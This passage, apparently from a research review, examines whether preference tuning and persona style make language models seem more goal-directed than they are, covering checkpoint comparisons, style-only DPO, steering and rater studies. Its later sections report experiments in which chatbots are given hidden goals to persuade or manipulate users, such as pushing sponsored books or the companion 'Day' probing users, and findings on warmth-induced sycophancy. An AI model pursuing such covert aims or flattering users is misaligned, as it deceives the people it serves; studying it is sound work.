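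Researchers can separate these effects by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes checkpoints for its Olmo and Tülu models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the versions its researchers downloaded in late September and early October 2026. Olmo 2 comes in four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), Olmo 3 has 7 billion, and Olmo 3.1 has 32 billion. Each has a base model, an SFT version, a version after direct preference optimisation (DPO, a common method of preference tuning), and a final version. Tülu 3, which Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1, has the same tuning stages at 8 billion parameters.

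The Olmo 3 family also allows comparisons between different kinds and amounts of tuning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main lines of tuned models, Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. A third line, RL-Zero, is trained by applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model. Its maths and code versions could show what rewards for completing tasks do without any training on demonstrations or preferences. In December 2025, Ai2 updated its *Olmo 3* announcement to add Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which it made by continuing the original model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days. Experimenters can therefore compare models that received less and more of the same training.

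Two features of the Olmo 3 recipe complicate the comparison:

- The "base" model isn't trained only on ordinary text. Late in base training, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for tuning. They also release checkpoints from before this point, which are closer to a pure text predictor.
- The preference data aren't a simple record of what people liked. Ettinger and colleagues curate contrasting pairs of answers by an approach called Delta Learning, and for the Instruct line they adjust the lengths to encourage concise replies. This could remove wordy expressions of enthusiasm that ordinary raters would have rewarded.

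Even the earlier checkpoints may have learned from chatbot text on the web. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, treat OpenAI's old davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model because it predates the spread of such text, and compare it to steel made before atomic tests contaminated the supply.

A result from one model family could reflect one developer's choices, so the experiment should include other families. One candidate is Instella-MoE, released in September 2026. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists checkpoints from pretraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The five small models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, announced in November 2026, are all base models, so they could help show how agency cues develop during pretraining, but not what tuning adds.

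*Coopshift* (2026) uses this design to study cooperation. It compares 21 checkpoints: a base, an SFT and a further-tuned version from each of seven model families. Such a comparison requires the base model to be the SFT model's actual parent. InternLM2 has two plausible "base" releases, but one had extra pretraining that the SFT model's parent did not, so the researchers used the other. The cooperation results don't measure persistence, since a model could cooperate well and still give up at the first error. The tests of persistence and drift described earlier used finished models, so they can't show at which stage of training the persistence appeared. Running the falling-tower test on the Olmo checkpoints would be a natural next step.

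### Preference tuning for style alone

Ordinary preference data reward style and substance together, but an experimenter can separate them by making her own pairs. The DPO formula shows why this should work. For a request *x*, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

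Here π is the model during training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before it, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If both answers take the same steps to merge the files, making those steps more likely does little to lower the loss. The loss falls mainly when the model favors whatever distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one, which in this case would be its style.

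Çalık and Akkus (2025) did something close to this in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*. They had one large model write questions and another answer each question twice, once with instructions to sound human and once with instructions to sound formal and impersonal. The human-sounding answer was the chosen one in all 10,884 pairs. They then applied DPO to three official instruction models using LoRA, which limits how much training can alter a model.

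To test the result, the researchers showed people a reply from a fine-tuned model beside one from the official version, without labels or emojis, and asked which was more human-like. Over 2,000 votes, people picked the fine-tuned version 89.6% of the time for Llama 3 8B, 89.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 79.6% for Mistral Nemo. Most of the voters were high-school students who weren't native English speakers, and the test questions came from the same process as the training questions. The preference might be weaker for other people and topics, but it is so large that it probably wouldn't disappear.

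The study tested human-likeness, not goals. Nobody asked the voters whether either model was pursuing anything, or what it would do after a setback.

The benchmark results are mixed evidence that the training changed only style. The average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed for Llama and Qwen, and rose by about one point for Mistral. But scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell by 9.1 points for Llama, 3.0 for Qwen and 9.3 for Mistral. Of the six benchmarks, IFEval is the closest to a test of goal pursuit. The drop may only reflect a conflict between chatty replies and rules about format, but an experimenter couldn't assume that the tuned model would pursue a goal as persistently as before. Some of the stability is also uninformative, because Qwen scored zero on the hardest maths problems both before and after the training,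 so that test couldn't have detected a decline.

Some of the pairs also differed in content as well as style. In one, the chosen answer falsely claims to recall advice from the speaker's grandmother, while the rejected answer explains that a language model has no personal experiences.

A cleaner experiment, which is only a proposal here, could start from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct and train four copies by DPO:

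- One copy gets ordinary preference data.
- A style copy gets pairs that take the same steps, reach the same result and have similar lengths. The chosen answer contains agency cues such as "I really want to get this right", and the rejected answer is neutral.
- A pursuit copy gets pairs in the same flat style. After an error, the chosen answer tries another method and the rejected answer stops.
- A control copy gets the style pairs with the choice made at random, to show what extra training does by itself.

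If the style copy gained in ratings but not in persistence, and the pursuit copy did the reverse, that would be a double dissociation, and the experimenter would know the content of the training that produced it. The style pairs should avoid lines like "I'll keep going until it opens", because such a line states a commitment as well as giving a cue, and the model may go on to write text consistent with that commitment.

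The style copy might become more persistent anyway. Marks and colleagues argue that training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and they use this to explain why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people. A character who sounds determined may also act determined, so training a model to sound determined could also make it act that way to some degree. That would count against the idea that approval can inflate the cues without affecting anything else.

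The suspected mechanism also requires raters to prefer purposeful answers, which this design doesn't test because the experimenter chose those answers herself. To test it, she would need to show the style pairs to ordinary raters and ask only which answer they prefer. If they picked the purposeful one about half the time, their approval would not favor these cues, even if DPO could easily train them in.

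### What tuning is known to change

Lin and colleagues had a tuned model answer 1,000 questions, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token of the answers, given the same preceding text. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that tuning changed most were largely stylistic, such as "Thank", "glad" and "However", along with words used in apologies and refusals.

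This fits the idea that tuning mainly changes how a model sounds, but it doesn't show that behaviour stays the same. In a 200-token reply, the base model would have preferred a different token at about 45 points. One of these could decide whether a reply to an error begins with "Sorry" or "Let's". The method also has the base model predict each token from the tuned model's preceding text, so it can't show what the base model would have written by itself.

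Preference tuning can make a model's writing less personal. Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of a human text and measured the style of the continuation. Most models moved away from "involved" writing, which is rich in second-person pronouns and verbs such as "believe", towards informational writing. They also made references more explicit. The base version of Llama 3.1 matched the human texts best overall, while its tuned version matched some of them very poorly.

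The models were continuing someone else's essay, so this doesn't rule out an increase in agency cues when the model speaks as an assistant in conversation. The prompts also differed, because the tuned models treated the text as a problem to solve unless a system prompt told them to continue it, while the base models needed no system prompt. Prompts alone had a large effect on style. With ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo resembled newer OpenAI models more than it resembled itself with a short prompt.

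Companies may also train models to deny having minds. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) switched off an internal component associated with safety training in three tuned models. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' average rating of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 4.77, and of their own agency from 2.78 to 5.80. They conclude that safety training suppresses such claims.

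The ratings also rose for animals, chatbots and other technology, but not significantly for humans, whose ratings were already near 7. Perhaps removing the component made the models more willing to agree with unusual statements in general. Switching off one component also isn't the same as undoing the training. Kim and colleagues compared a base model with its tuned version only for Llama 3 8B, and only in internal activity. Tuning had made the patterns for attributing minds and for safe answers more opposed. They neither asked people to rate the models nor tested whether the models pursued goals. The study gives a reason to expect that tuning reduces some agency cues, at least explicit claims to have a mind.

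In 2024, researchers usually compared base models with chat models made by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that these chat models had become worse at predicting other people's text, and that further training on such text didn't fully restore the skill. They were better at predicting their own text. Among 100 answers sampled for the same prompt, many contained the same long phrases in the same order, as if they followed an outline. A probe of a model's internal activity also predicted its next few tokens more accurately after RLHF.

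Li and colleagues interpret the recurring phrases as a blueprint that lets the model plan ahead. They may be right, but less varied text is also easier to predict, and the probe looked only three tokens past the next one. A model could also follow the same outline every time and still stop at the first file it can't read. Repeated runs of a tuned model on one task may be nearly identical, so an experimenter would learn more from testing it on thirty different obstacles than from repeating one obstacle thirty times. The study also compared base models with finished ones, so some of the effect may come from training on demonstrations rather than on human preferences.

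### Four possible results

If ratings, cue counts and persistence tests at every training stage show that preference tuning raises the cues and the ratings while persistence stays level, this supports the suspicion that approval training makes models sound more purposeful than they are. The evidence is convincing only if the persistence test can detect a planted goal and the rise occurs during preference tuning rather than during training on demonstrations. Even then, human approval may not have selected the cues directly. Marks and colleagues report that Claude models express joy and distress, although the researchers know of nothing in the training that would directly encourage this. They suggest that the model is predicting how a person in the Assistant's position would react. The style copy and the raters' choices between style pairs would help to distinguish direct selection by raters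 from this kind of prediction.

Cue decoupling concerns how well cues predict behaviour, so a rise in cues alone doesn't show it. If every reply gains two enthusiastic phrases, the more enthusiastic replies may still come from more persistent runs. The experimenter would have to check, within each training stage, whether cues predict what the model does next.

Tuning might instead raise persistence without changing the cues or the ratings. Approval training would then improve the model's behavior without people noticing, and users would underestimate the tuned model. If persistence rose only after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, we would learn nothing from the rise about approval training.

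If both rise, the obvious reading is that tuned models sound more purposeful because they are. The stages can overturn that reading, as these invented figures show:

| Stage | Rating of purposefulness (out of 7) | Tries another method when blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with plain examples | 3.0 | 20% |
| After demonstrations | 4.0 | 30% |
| After preference tuning | 5.5 | 30% |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks | 5.5 | 60% |

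Preference tuning raised the rating without affecting persistence, and reinforcement learning raised persistence without affecting the rating. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would miss this and conclude that ratings track behaviour. If both had risen during preference tuning, either approval training or greater ability could have explained the change.

Finally, tuning might suppress the cues. Çalık and Akkus complain that official instruction models keep interrupting conversations to say they are only language models, and Kim and colleagues suggest that such disclaimers come from safety training. If persistence held steady or rose while the cues became less frequent, people would tend to underrate the tuned model, as they do the terse agent. This would show that the company's full tuning process doesn't inflate the impression of purpose. Training for human approval could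 still inflate it, though, if a rule against claiming feelings cancelled out the effect. The copy trained on ordinary preferences, with no examples about the model's own nature, would better test the effect of approval alone.

Preference tuning may well make some agency cues more common and others less common. For example, a model can learn both to deny that it wants anything and to say that it is glad to help. These changes could cancel out in a single total of all agency cues, so an experiment should separately count claims about having a mind, expressions of enthusiasm, and statements about what the model will do next.

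## Can a model's persona style be changed while its behaviour stays the same?

Preference tuning on style alone may still change a model's behaviour, because a model that learns to sound determined may also start to act that way. An experimenter can also vary persona style by changing the system prompt, altering the model's internal activity while it writes, or rewriting the messages in a finished transcript. Only rewriting guarantees identical behaviour, but it means that participants read a transcript instead of using the system.

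| Method | What stays fixed | What can change along with the style | What is less realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a finished log | Every action and its result | What the words claim | People can't talk to the system |
| System prompt | The model's parameters | Any message or action | Very little |
| Steering internal activity | The parameters and the prompt | Any message or action | Strong steering can garble the text |
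| Fine-tuning | The starting model and the training method | Any message or action | Very little |

### Rewriting the words around one action log

Suppose the spreadsheet agent has merged six files and has trouble with the seventh. The experimenter saves a log of its actions and writes two sets of messages to go with them:

| What the agent did | Plain version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to open file 7 and got an error | "File 7 did not open." | "Oh no, file 7 didn't open!" |
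| Tried again and got the same error | "Second attempt failed." | "Still no luck. How frustrating!" |
| Converted the file to another format and opened it | "File 7 converted and opened." | "I converted file 7, and I'm so happy it opened!" |
| Merged the file | "7 of 12 files merged." | "That's 7 of 12 merged. I really want to get this done for you!" |

One group of raters sees the plain version and another sees the warm one. Both forecast how likely the agent is to try a different method if file 9 won't open either. Because the actions are the same, any reliable difference between the forecasts must come from the wording. The darts experiment used the same approach.

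The wording can still add false information about the actions. For example, "I tried everything I could think of" would exaggerate what this agent did. To check for this, other people could each read one version and list the agent's actions. The lists should match across versions.

"I won't give up" is harder to classify. It conveys determination, which is a matter of style, but it is also a claim about future behaviour. A rater who raises her forecast after reading it may just be taking the system at its word. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can write the promise in both tones, for example "Work will continue until all files are merged" and "I won't give up until every file is merged!" These are invented average forecasts that the agent will try another method:

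| | Plain tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | 50% | 55% |
| Promise | 70% | 75% |

Here warmth adds 5 percentage points and the promise adds 20. If the experimenter had compared only the plain log without a promise and the warm log with one, she would have wrongly attributed all 25 points to tone.

The promise is not evidence in this experiment, because the experimenter added it. Raters may still be reasonable to believe it, since it could be good evidence if the system had written it.

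She also has to decide which system the forecasts are about, since no model both did this work and wrote the warm messages. If a model continues from the warm log, it will process the promise as its own earlier output and may act on it, so the two versions of the log could lead to different behaviour. It is safer to let the original agent continue from its original log and score both groups' forecasts against what it does.

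This method could also be run live, with a second model rewording the agent's messages before they reach the user while the agent keeps only its own wording in its context. The rewording could then affect the agent's actions only through the user's replies. For example, a warmer tone might make the user more patient or encouraging, and her replies could change what the agent does. Scripted replies would prevent this but would make the conversation less natural.

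### Prompts, steering and fine-tuning

A system prompt is the easiest way to change style in a live conversation. But the prompt can also affect the model's actions, so an instruction to sound enthusiastic might also encourage the model, as "really go for it" did in Blocksworld. The experimenter can tell the model to change only its tone, but she still has to measure whether its actions stayed the same.

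Steering changes the model's internal activity directly. In a simple form, the experimenter runs the model on warm and plain versions of the same texts, averages its activity at one layer for each set, and adds a multiple of the difference whenever the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar h_{\text{warm}} - \bar h_{\text{plain}})$$

Here *h* is the activity at that layer, $\bar h_{\text{warm}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{plain}}$ are the two averages, and α sets the strength. Subtracting the averages should remove whatever the two sets of texts have in common. But if the warm texts also contain more promises, the difference will include promising as well as warmth. Steering with a random vector of the same size would show how much any disturbance of that size affects behaviour.

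An experimenter could steer an agent only while it writes to the user, and not while it writes commands. But the warm messages would still be in the context when the model chose its next command, so they could influence that choice. Internal changes can also have broad effects, as Kim and colleagues found when they switched off a component associated with safety training.

Fine-tuning builds the persona into the model, so users can talk to it without a special prompt. But the experimenter has little control over what else the model learns, so she needs at least a second copy, trained on the same conversations in a plain style, for comparison.

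### What style does to people's impressions

There is good evidence that a chatbot's style affects how human it seems. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) introduced AnthroBench, which tracks 14 humanlike behaviours, including empathy, first-person pronouns and claims to have a body. To check that these behaviours affect people, they had 1,101 participants talk to Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. A system prompt made the behaviours frequent for 565 participants and rare for the other 536.

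On the Godspeed questionnaire, the average rating of human-likeness was 4 out of 5 in the high-frequency group and 3.25 in the low-frequency group. The rank-biserial correlation, a measure of effect size, was .411, so a random person from the high-frequency group would give a higher rating than a random person from the low-frequency group about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The participants also wrote short descriptions of the chatbot, which the researchers scored with AnthroScore. In the high-frequency group, the median description was about four times as likely to present the chatbot as human as it was to present it as non-human, compared with three times in the low-frequency group.

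Both outcomes concern human-likeness rather than goals. People also had little chance to observe persistence in the conversations, because the researchers chose conversational scenarios, such as getting advice, instead of tasks with an end product, such as writing a CV.

In their automated tests, at least half of the first appearances of nine of the 14 behaviours came after the opening reply. An experimenter who checks a style manipulation only on single replies could therefore miss many of the cues that people will see.

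In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied several traits of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 at once. Each of 115 people had 18 exchanges with the chatbot. For 58 of them, prompts set its warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, the prompts varied its affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding the user's point of view). People rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 after every two exchanges.

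Raising warmth from minimal to maximal increased ratings of human-likeness by 1.31 points, mostly between minimal and medium. Affective empathy had a smaller effect (0.49 points), as did cognitive empathy (0.37). Competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, but it raised trust by 2.31 points and usefulness by 3.02. Kadambi and colleagues report the effect of warmth as *d* = 0.40. They appear to have divided the test statistic by the square root of its degrees of freedom, rather than the difference by the spread of the ratings, so the differences in points are easier to compare with other studies.

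The prompt defined competence partly as a perceived ability to achieve goals, but no question was about whether the chatbot was trying to achieve any. The closest item was about whether the AI could "understand your intent", meaning the user's.

The prompts also changed more than one impression at a time. The highest warmth setting raised competence ratings by 0.40 points compared with the lowest, and the highest competence setting raised warmth ratings by 0.86. Similarly, in an experiment on persona style, people could rate a chatbot as more purposeful because it seems more competent.

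Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, varied what people were told about language models, not how a model wrote. They randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a video under five minutes long that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. For human-likeness, the average ratings were 2.62 and 2.15.

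Of these three experiments, only this one asked about a system's own intentions. "Having intentions" was one of the 40 capacities people rated, and a statistical analysis grouped it with mostly emotional ones. The group's average rating was 2.15 after the companion video and 1.62 otherwise, but this doesn't show how much the rating for intentions changed. People were also rating language models in general, so the results don't show whether they expected a particular model to finish a task. Some people may have been repeating the video's message, since it called language models "social and intelligent beings". However, the effect remained when Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities that the video had mentioned.

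Nine months later, they found the same effect in 604 new people, who also answered factual questions with help from an invented system called Theta. Theta's answers came from the same fixed set whichever video people had seen, so its behaviour could not explain any difference between the groups. People's answers agreed with Theta's 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 75.8% after no video, not a significant difference. Changing people's beliefs about a system's mind may therefore have little effect on how they use it, which is another reason to ask people for forecasts as well as ratings.

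### Simulated users and the assistant's style

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect of style in 23,400 simulated conversations, in which language models played both the user and the assistant. The assistant was neutral, sycophantic (told to go along with the user and put the user's comfort first) or prosocial (told to encourage the user's independence).

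Instead of giving the users a questionnaire, Yan and colleagues coded each message for who attributes a mind to whom. The code has four directions:

- The user describes their own mental state, as in "I'm feeling optimistic!"
- The assistant presents itself as having a mind, as in "I think that's smart".
- The user treats the assistant as having a mind, as in "What do you think?"
- The assistant describes the user's mind, as in "It sounds like you have a great plan already".

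The main outcome was the share of a simulated user's messages that treated the assistant as having a mind. Sycophantic instructions raised this share by 1.0 percentage point, and prosocial instructions changed it by about zero. Yet the sycophantic instructions raised the share of the assistant's own messages that presented it as having a mind by 15.2 percentage points. If real people reacted as the simulated users did, there would be much less reason to worry that agency cues like these make an assistant seem more purposeful than it is.

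The coding is reasonably reliable. Two trained people agreed closely on the main outcome, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .90 (1 is perfect agreement), but they coded only 30 messages, six or seven of which were positive. The researchers then trained a smaller model to label the whole dataset, and it labelled as positive four of the six messages that both people had marked as positive. Its labels agreed well with a larger model's on far more data, but if it misses a third of the positives, any true effect will look about a third smaller.

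The simulated users are a more serious problem. Results depended heavily on which model played the user. For example, telling the user to act anxious about attachment raised the main outcome by 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user, but by only 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did. Yan and colleagues also cite a study that ran a simulation alongside an experiment with people, in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the people than to the simulated users. A simulation with that bias would tend to find that an assistant's style has little effect, even if people would notice it.

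The coding also records only what users write. A person can expect a chatbot to keep working without saying so, or ask "What do you think?" out of habit. The coding doesn't separate goals from other mental states either. The near-zero result therefore doesn't contradict the AnthroBench experiment, which used human participants, different prompts and a rating of human-likeness. Yan and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test with people.

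### When a warmer style changes behaviour

The best-known evidence that style is hard to change without also changing behaviour comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025). They rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 message-reply pairs from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions with checkable answers.

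The warm models' error rates were higher on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after allowing for differences between models and tasks, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The gap was larger when the user mentioned feeling sad (11.9 points) or stated a false belief (11 points). The models' behaviour changed even though the content of the training replies was kept the same.

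The training barely changed the models' general ability. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, only the smallest model's score clearly dropped, and only on one test. An experimenter who relied on these tests would have concluded that the training had changed only the style.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also trained two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Errors rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning alone didn't seem to cause the warm models' extra errors. Putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects than training, but still raised errors by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. The researchers conclude that warmth itself makes the models less reliable. *Nature* published a version of the study in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make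 more mistakes* (2026).

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), a later study, disputes how much of the damage comes from warmth. It compares models trained on the same data with and without warm rewriting, and attributes much of the decline after fine-tuning to distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations differ from the text the model would otherwise produce. The effects of warmth varied by task, model and method. However, reinforcement learning for empathy also weakened factual recall, so the study doesn't rule out empathy as a cause.

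The cold models seem to count against this explanation, since they were trained on the same conversations and did not become much less accurate. But a direct, concise style may itself improve accuracy, which could hide a loss caused by the data. Training on the replies in their original wording is a better control, because it adds neither warmth nor coldness.

If the data cause the decline, a plain copy trained on the same conversations will decline too, and comparing it with the warm copy will cancel out the effect. If warmth causes the decline, no control can remove it, and the experimenter will have to measure the change in behaviour and report it alongside the ratings.

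Giving a model a character to play can have a similar effect. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models and found that nine were more sycophantic when they played more agreeable characters. The correlation was very strong in Olmo 3 7B (*r* = .85), whose model family would suit a comparison of training stages, but moderately negative in GPT-OSS 20B (*r* = −.48). The positive correlations are partly unsurprising, because being agreeable includes being willing to agree. An experimenter who wants to vary only style should choose traits that don't already describe the behaviour she plans to measure.

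These results concern accuracy and agreement, not persistence. A model that agrees more easily might also give up a goal more easily when a user objects, but this is a guess. That would not invalidate the experiment, because a style that raised forecasts of persistence and lowered actual persistence would produce a double dissociation in Schmidt's sense. It would be a bigger problem if the warm style made the model more persistent, because people who expected more persistence from the warm version would be partly right.

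### Testing whether behaviour stayed the same

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two versions of a system behave alike, because a small experiment can miss a large effect. Suppose a plain version tries another method in 32 of 40 runs (80%) and a warm version does so in 28 of 40 (70%). The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 29 percentage points to a rise of 9, so the warm version could be much less persistent.

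An equivalence test asks whether the difference is small enough not to matter. Before collecting data, the experimenter fixes a margin Δ, such as 10 points. She then tests whether she can rule out both a drop of at least Δ and a rise of at least Δ. If $\hat d$ is the observed difference and SE is its standard error, the versions count as equivalent at the usual 5% level when

$$\frac{\hat d + \Delta}{\mathrm{SE}} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\hat d - \Delta}{\mathrm{SE}} < -1.645$$

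This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. Here are three invented experiments with a margin of 10 points:

| Runs of each version | Plain | Warm | Difference | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 70% | −10 | −25.8 to +5.8 | Inconclusive |
| 500 | 80% | 78% | −2 | −6.2 to +2.2 | Equivalent |
| 5,000 | 80% | 77% | −3 | −4.4 to −1.6 | Equivalent, though significantly different from zero |

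With 500 runs, the result would have been inconclusive at a margin of 5 points and equivalent at a margin of 7. An experimenter who chose the margin after seeing the interval could therefore get the answer she wanted.

Yan and colleagues used an equivalence margin of 5 points in their simulation, and the effects of style on the main outcome fell within it. The effect of memory narrowly failed the equivalence test. When the assistant had facts about the user that supposedly came from earlier sessions, the main outcome rose by 3.2 points, which was significantly different from zero, and the 90% interval reached 5.1.

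The choice of margin needs to be justified, and this can be done using people's forecasts. Suppose a warm style raises the average forecast of another attempt by 25 points, and the test rules out a change in behaviour of 10 points or more. Then, ignoring uncertainty in the forecasts, at least 15 points of the increase don't reflect a change in behaviour. A margin of 30 points would be useless, because behaviour could have changed as much as the forecasts did.

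The 500 runs must also cover enough different situations. If they are 25 attempts at each of 20 broken files, the experimenter should calculate the difference between versions for each file and base the interval on those 20 differences. Otherwise, one file that happens to favour the plain version would count as 25 independent results. Yan and colleagues made a similar adjustment for conversations that shared a scenario.

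If two versions of a model with different persona styles score the same on a test, they match only on the behaviour the test measured. They could retry a failed merge equally often but differ in whether they stop once the merge becomes pointless. They could also score the same because the test can't show a difference. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, the smallest Qwen model was sycophantic 100% of the time, whatever character it played. Running the test first on a model that was deliberately given a goal would reveal this problem.

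## Can people tell whether a chatbot has been given a goal?

An experimenter can also keep persona style fixed and vary the goal. Suppose two chatbots recommend novels in the same friendly tone. Both are instructed to help the user choose, but the second also has a hidden goal of getting the user to choose one particular novel. If people can judge goals from behaviour, they should suspect the second chatbot of having a hidden goal more often than the first.

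The two chatbots can't send identical messages, because a chatbot that only talks can pursue a target only through what it writes. It might praise the target novel and mention flaws in the others. If the experimenter removed that difference, participants would have nothing to detect. A reasonable compromise is to match the chatbots on warmth, first-person speech and overall enthusiasm, but let them differ in how enthusiastic they are about each novel.

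The question to participants should name the specific goal, as in "Was it trying to get you to choose a particular book?", because someone who says only that the first chatbot "has a goal" may mean that it tries to be helpful.

### Planting a goal by prompt or by training

Giving a model a goal through its prompt takes minutes and doesn't change the model's parameters, and the experimenter can pick a new goal at random for each conversation. But the instruction can affect the model's tone, and the model may reveal the instruction if a user asks about it.

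To plant a goal by training, a researcher would fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant pursues the target. The prompt then contains no instruction that the model could reveal, and the goal may persist when the prompt changes. However, she can't tell from the training examples alone what the model learned. A thousand conversations that promote one novel could teach a model to promote that novel, anything by the same author, or whatever it mentions first. To find out, she would have to test the model on new requests and compare it with a copy trained on similar conversations without a target.

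*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes objectives that someone supplies in a prompt from incentives that arise unintentionally from training. Many suspicions about commercial chatbots, such as that they try to keep people talking, concern incentives from training. The main experiments on whether people notice a hidden aim supplied that aim in a prompt, so their results may not apply to these incentives.

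### Checking that the model pursues the goal

A model that has been given a goal may not pursue it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user request of about thirty tokens was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) looked for ten categories of hidden intention in existing models and found all ten in every model, but not in response to every prompt. If a participant's request switches off the planted goal and she says the chatbot has no goal, she has judged its behaviour correctly, but an experimenter who looked only at the prompt containing the goal would mark her wrong.

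In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran an experiment that shows how to check whether a chatbot is pursuing a goal. In it, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some chatbots had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books, while others showed those books first but described them neutrally.

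The software chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no better on average than the rest, and any consistent difference in how a chatbot described them must have come from the sponsorship. Chatbots told to persuade wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another book, and were far more likely to use superlatives or emotional language. Chatbots that only changed the order of the books showed almost no difference in wording. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with the persuasive chatbots and 26.8% of the time with those that only changed the order. Random choice would give 20%.

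Experimenters should measure a chatbot's attempts to influence users separately from its success, because success also depends on the user. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave Gemini 3 Pro covert goals in studies with 10,101 participants. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found no correlation between manipulative strategies and how much beliefs changed across 1,035 conversations. A chatbot can use many manipulative tactics without changing a user's mind, or succeed by giving ordinary reasons that a count of those tactics would miss.

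### A month with "Day"

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied what people infer about a chatbot's goals over weeks rather than minutes. They built a companion chatbot called Day and recruited 22 adults (average age 24) to talk to it. Participants knew that Day was an AI that imitated a person, but not that it had goals for each conversation. On average, they chatted for 3.4 hours across about nine sessions over 26 days.

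Before each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the participant's chat history to produce a plan with a psychological profile, advice on how to talk to the person, memories to bring up, and a few goals for the conversation. For example, one goal was to understand the roots of a participant's guilt and how it affected their relationships. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote Day's messages with the plan in its prompt.

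Each plan followed one of two strategies. Under the "vertical" strategy, Day kept asking about a subject even when the participant tried to deflect. Under the "horizontal" strategy, it changed the subject freely to learn new things about the participant.

Yun and colleagues then interviewed each participant in three stages. The participant first went through their own conversations and highlighted notable moments, then read excerpts from other people's. Finally, the interviewer showed them Day's profile of them, its advice, its memories and its goals.

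Half the participants (11 of 22) reported that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because of how it asked questions. One felt "pushed" by the constant questions and wanted time to relax. Another felt she was just following along while Day had more control. But four participants liked Day's initiative, and one thought Day was better than people at asking follow-up questions.

Sudden changes of topic also made Day seem intentional, because participants felt it was deliberately taking over. One woman was complaining about something when Day told her it was more curious about something else. She said this was what she meant by Day having "a mind of its own".

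Day could seem to have intentions both when it stayed on a subject and when it abandoned one. People may have been responding to who was leading the conversation rather than to whether it was moving toward a goal. This is a problem for anyone who treats a return to an earlier topic as a sign of a goal, because a chatbot that changes the subject at random can give a similar impression.

Persistence sometimes had the opposite effect. Eight participants found it "fake" when Day returned to a topic, and the conversation began to seem scripted to them.

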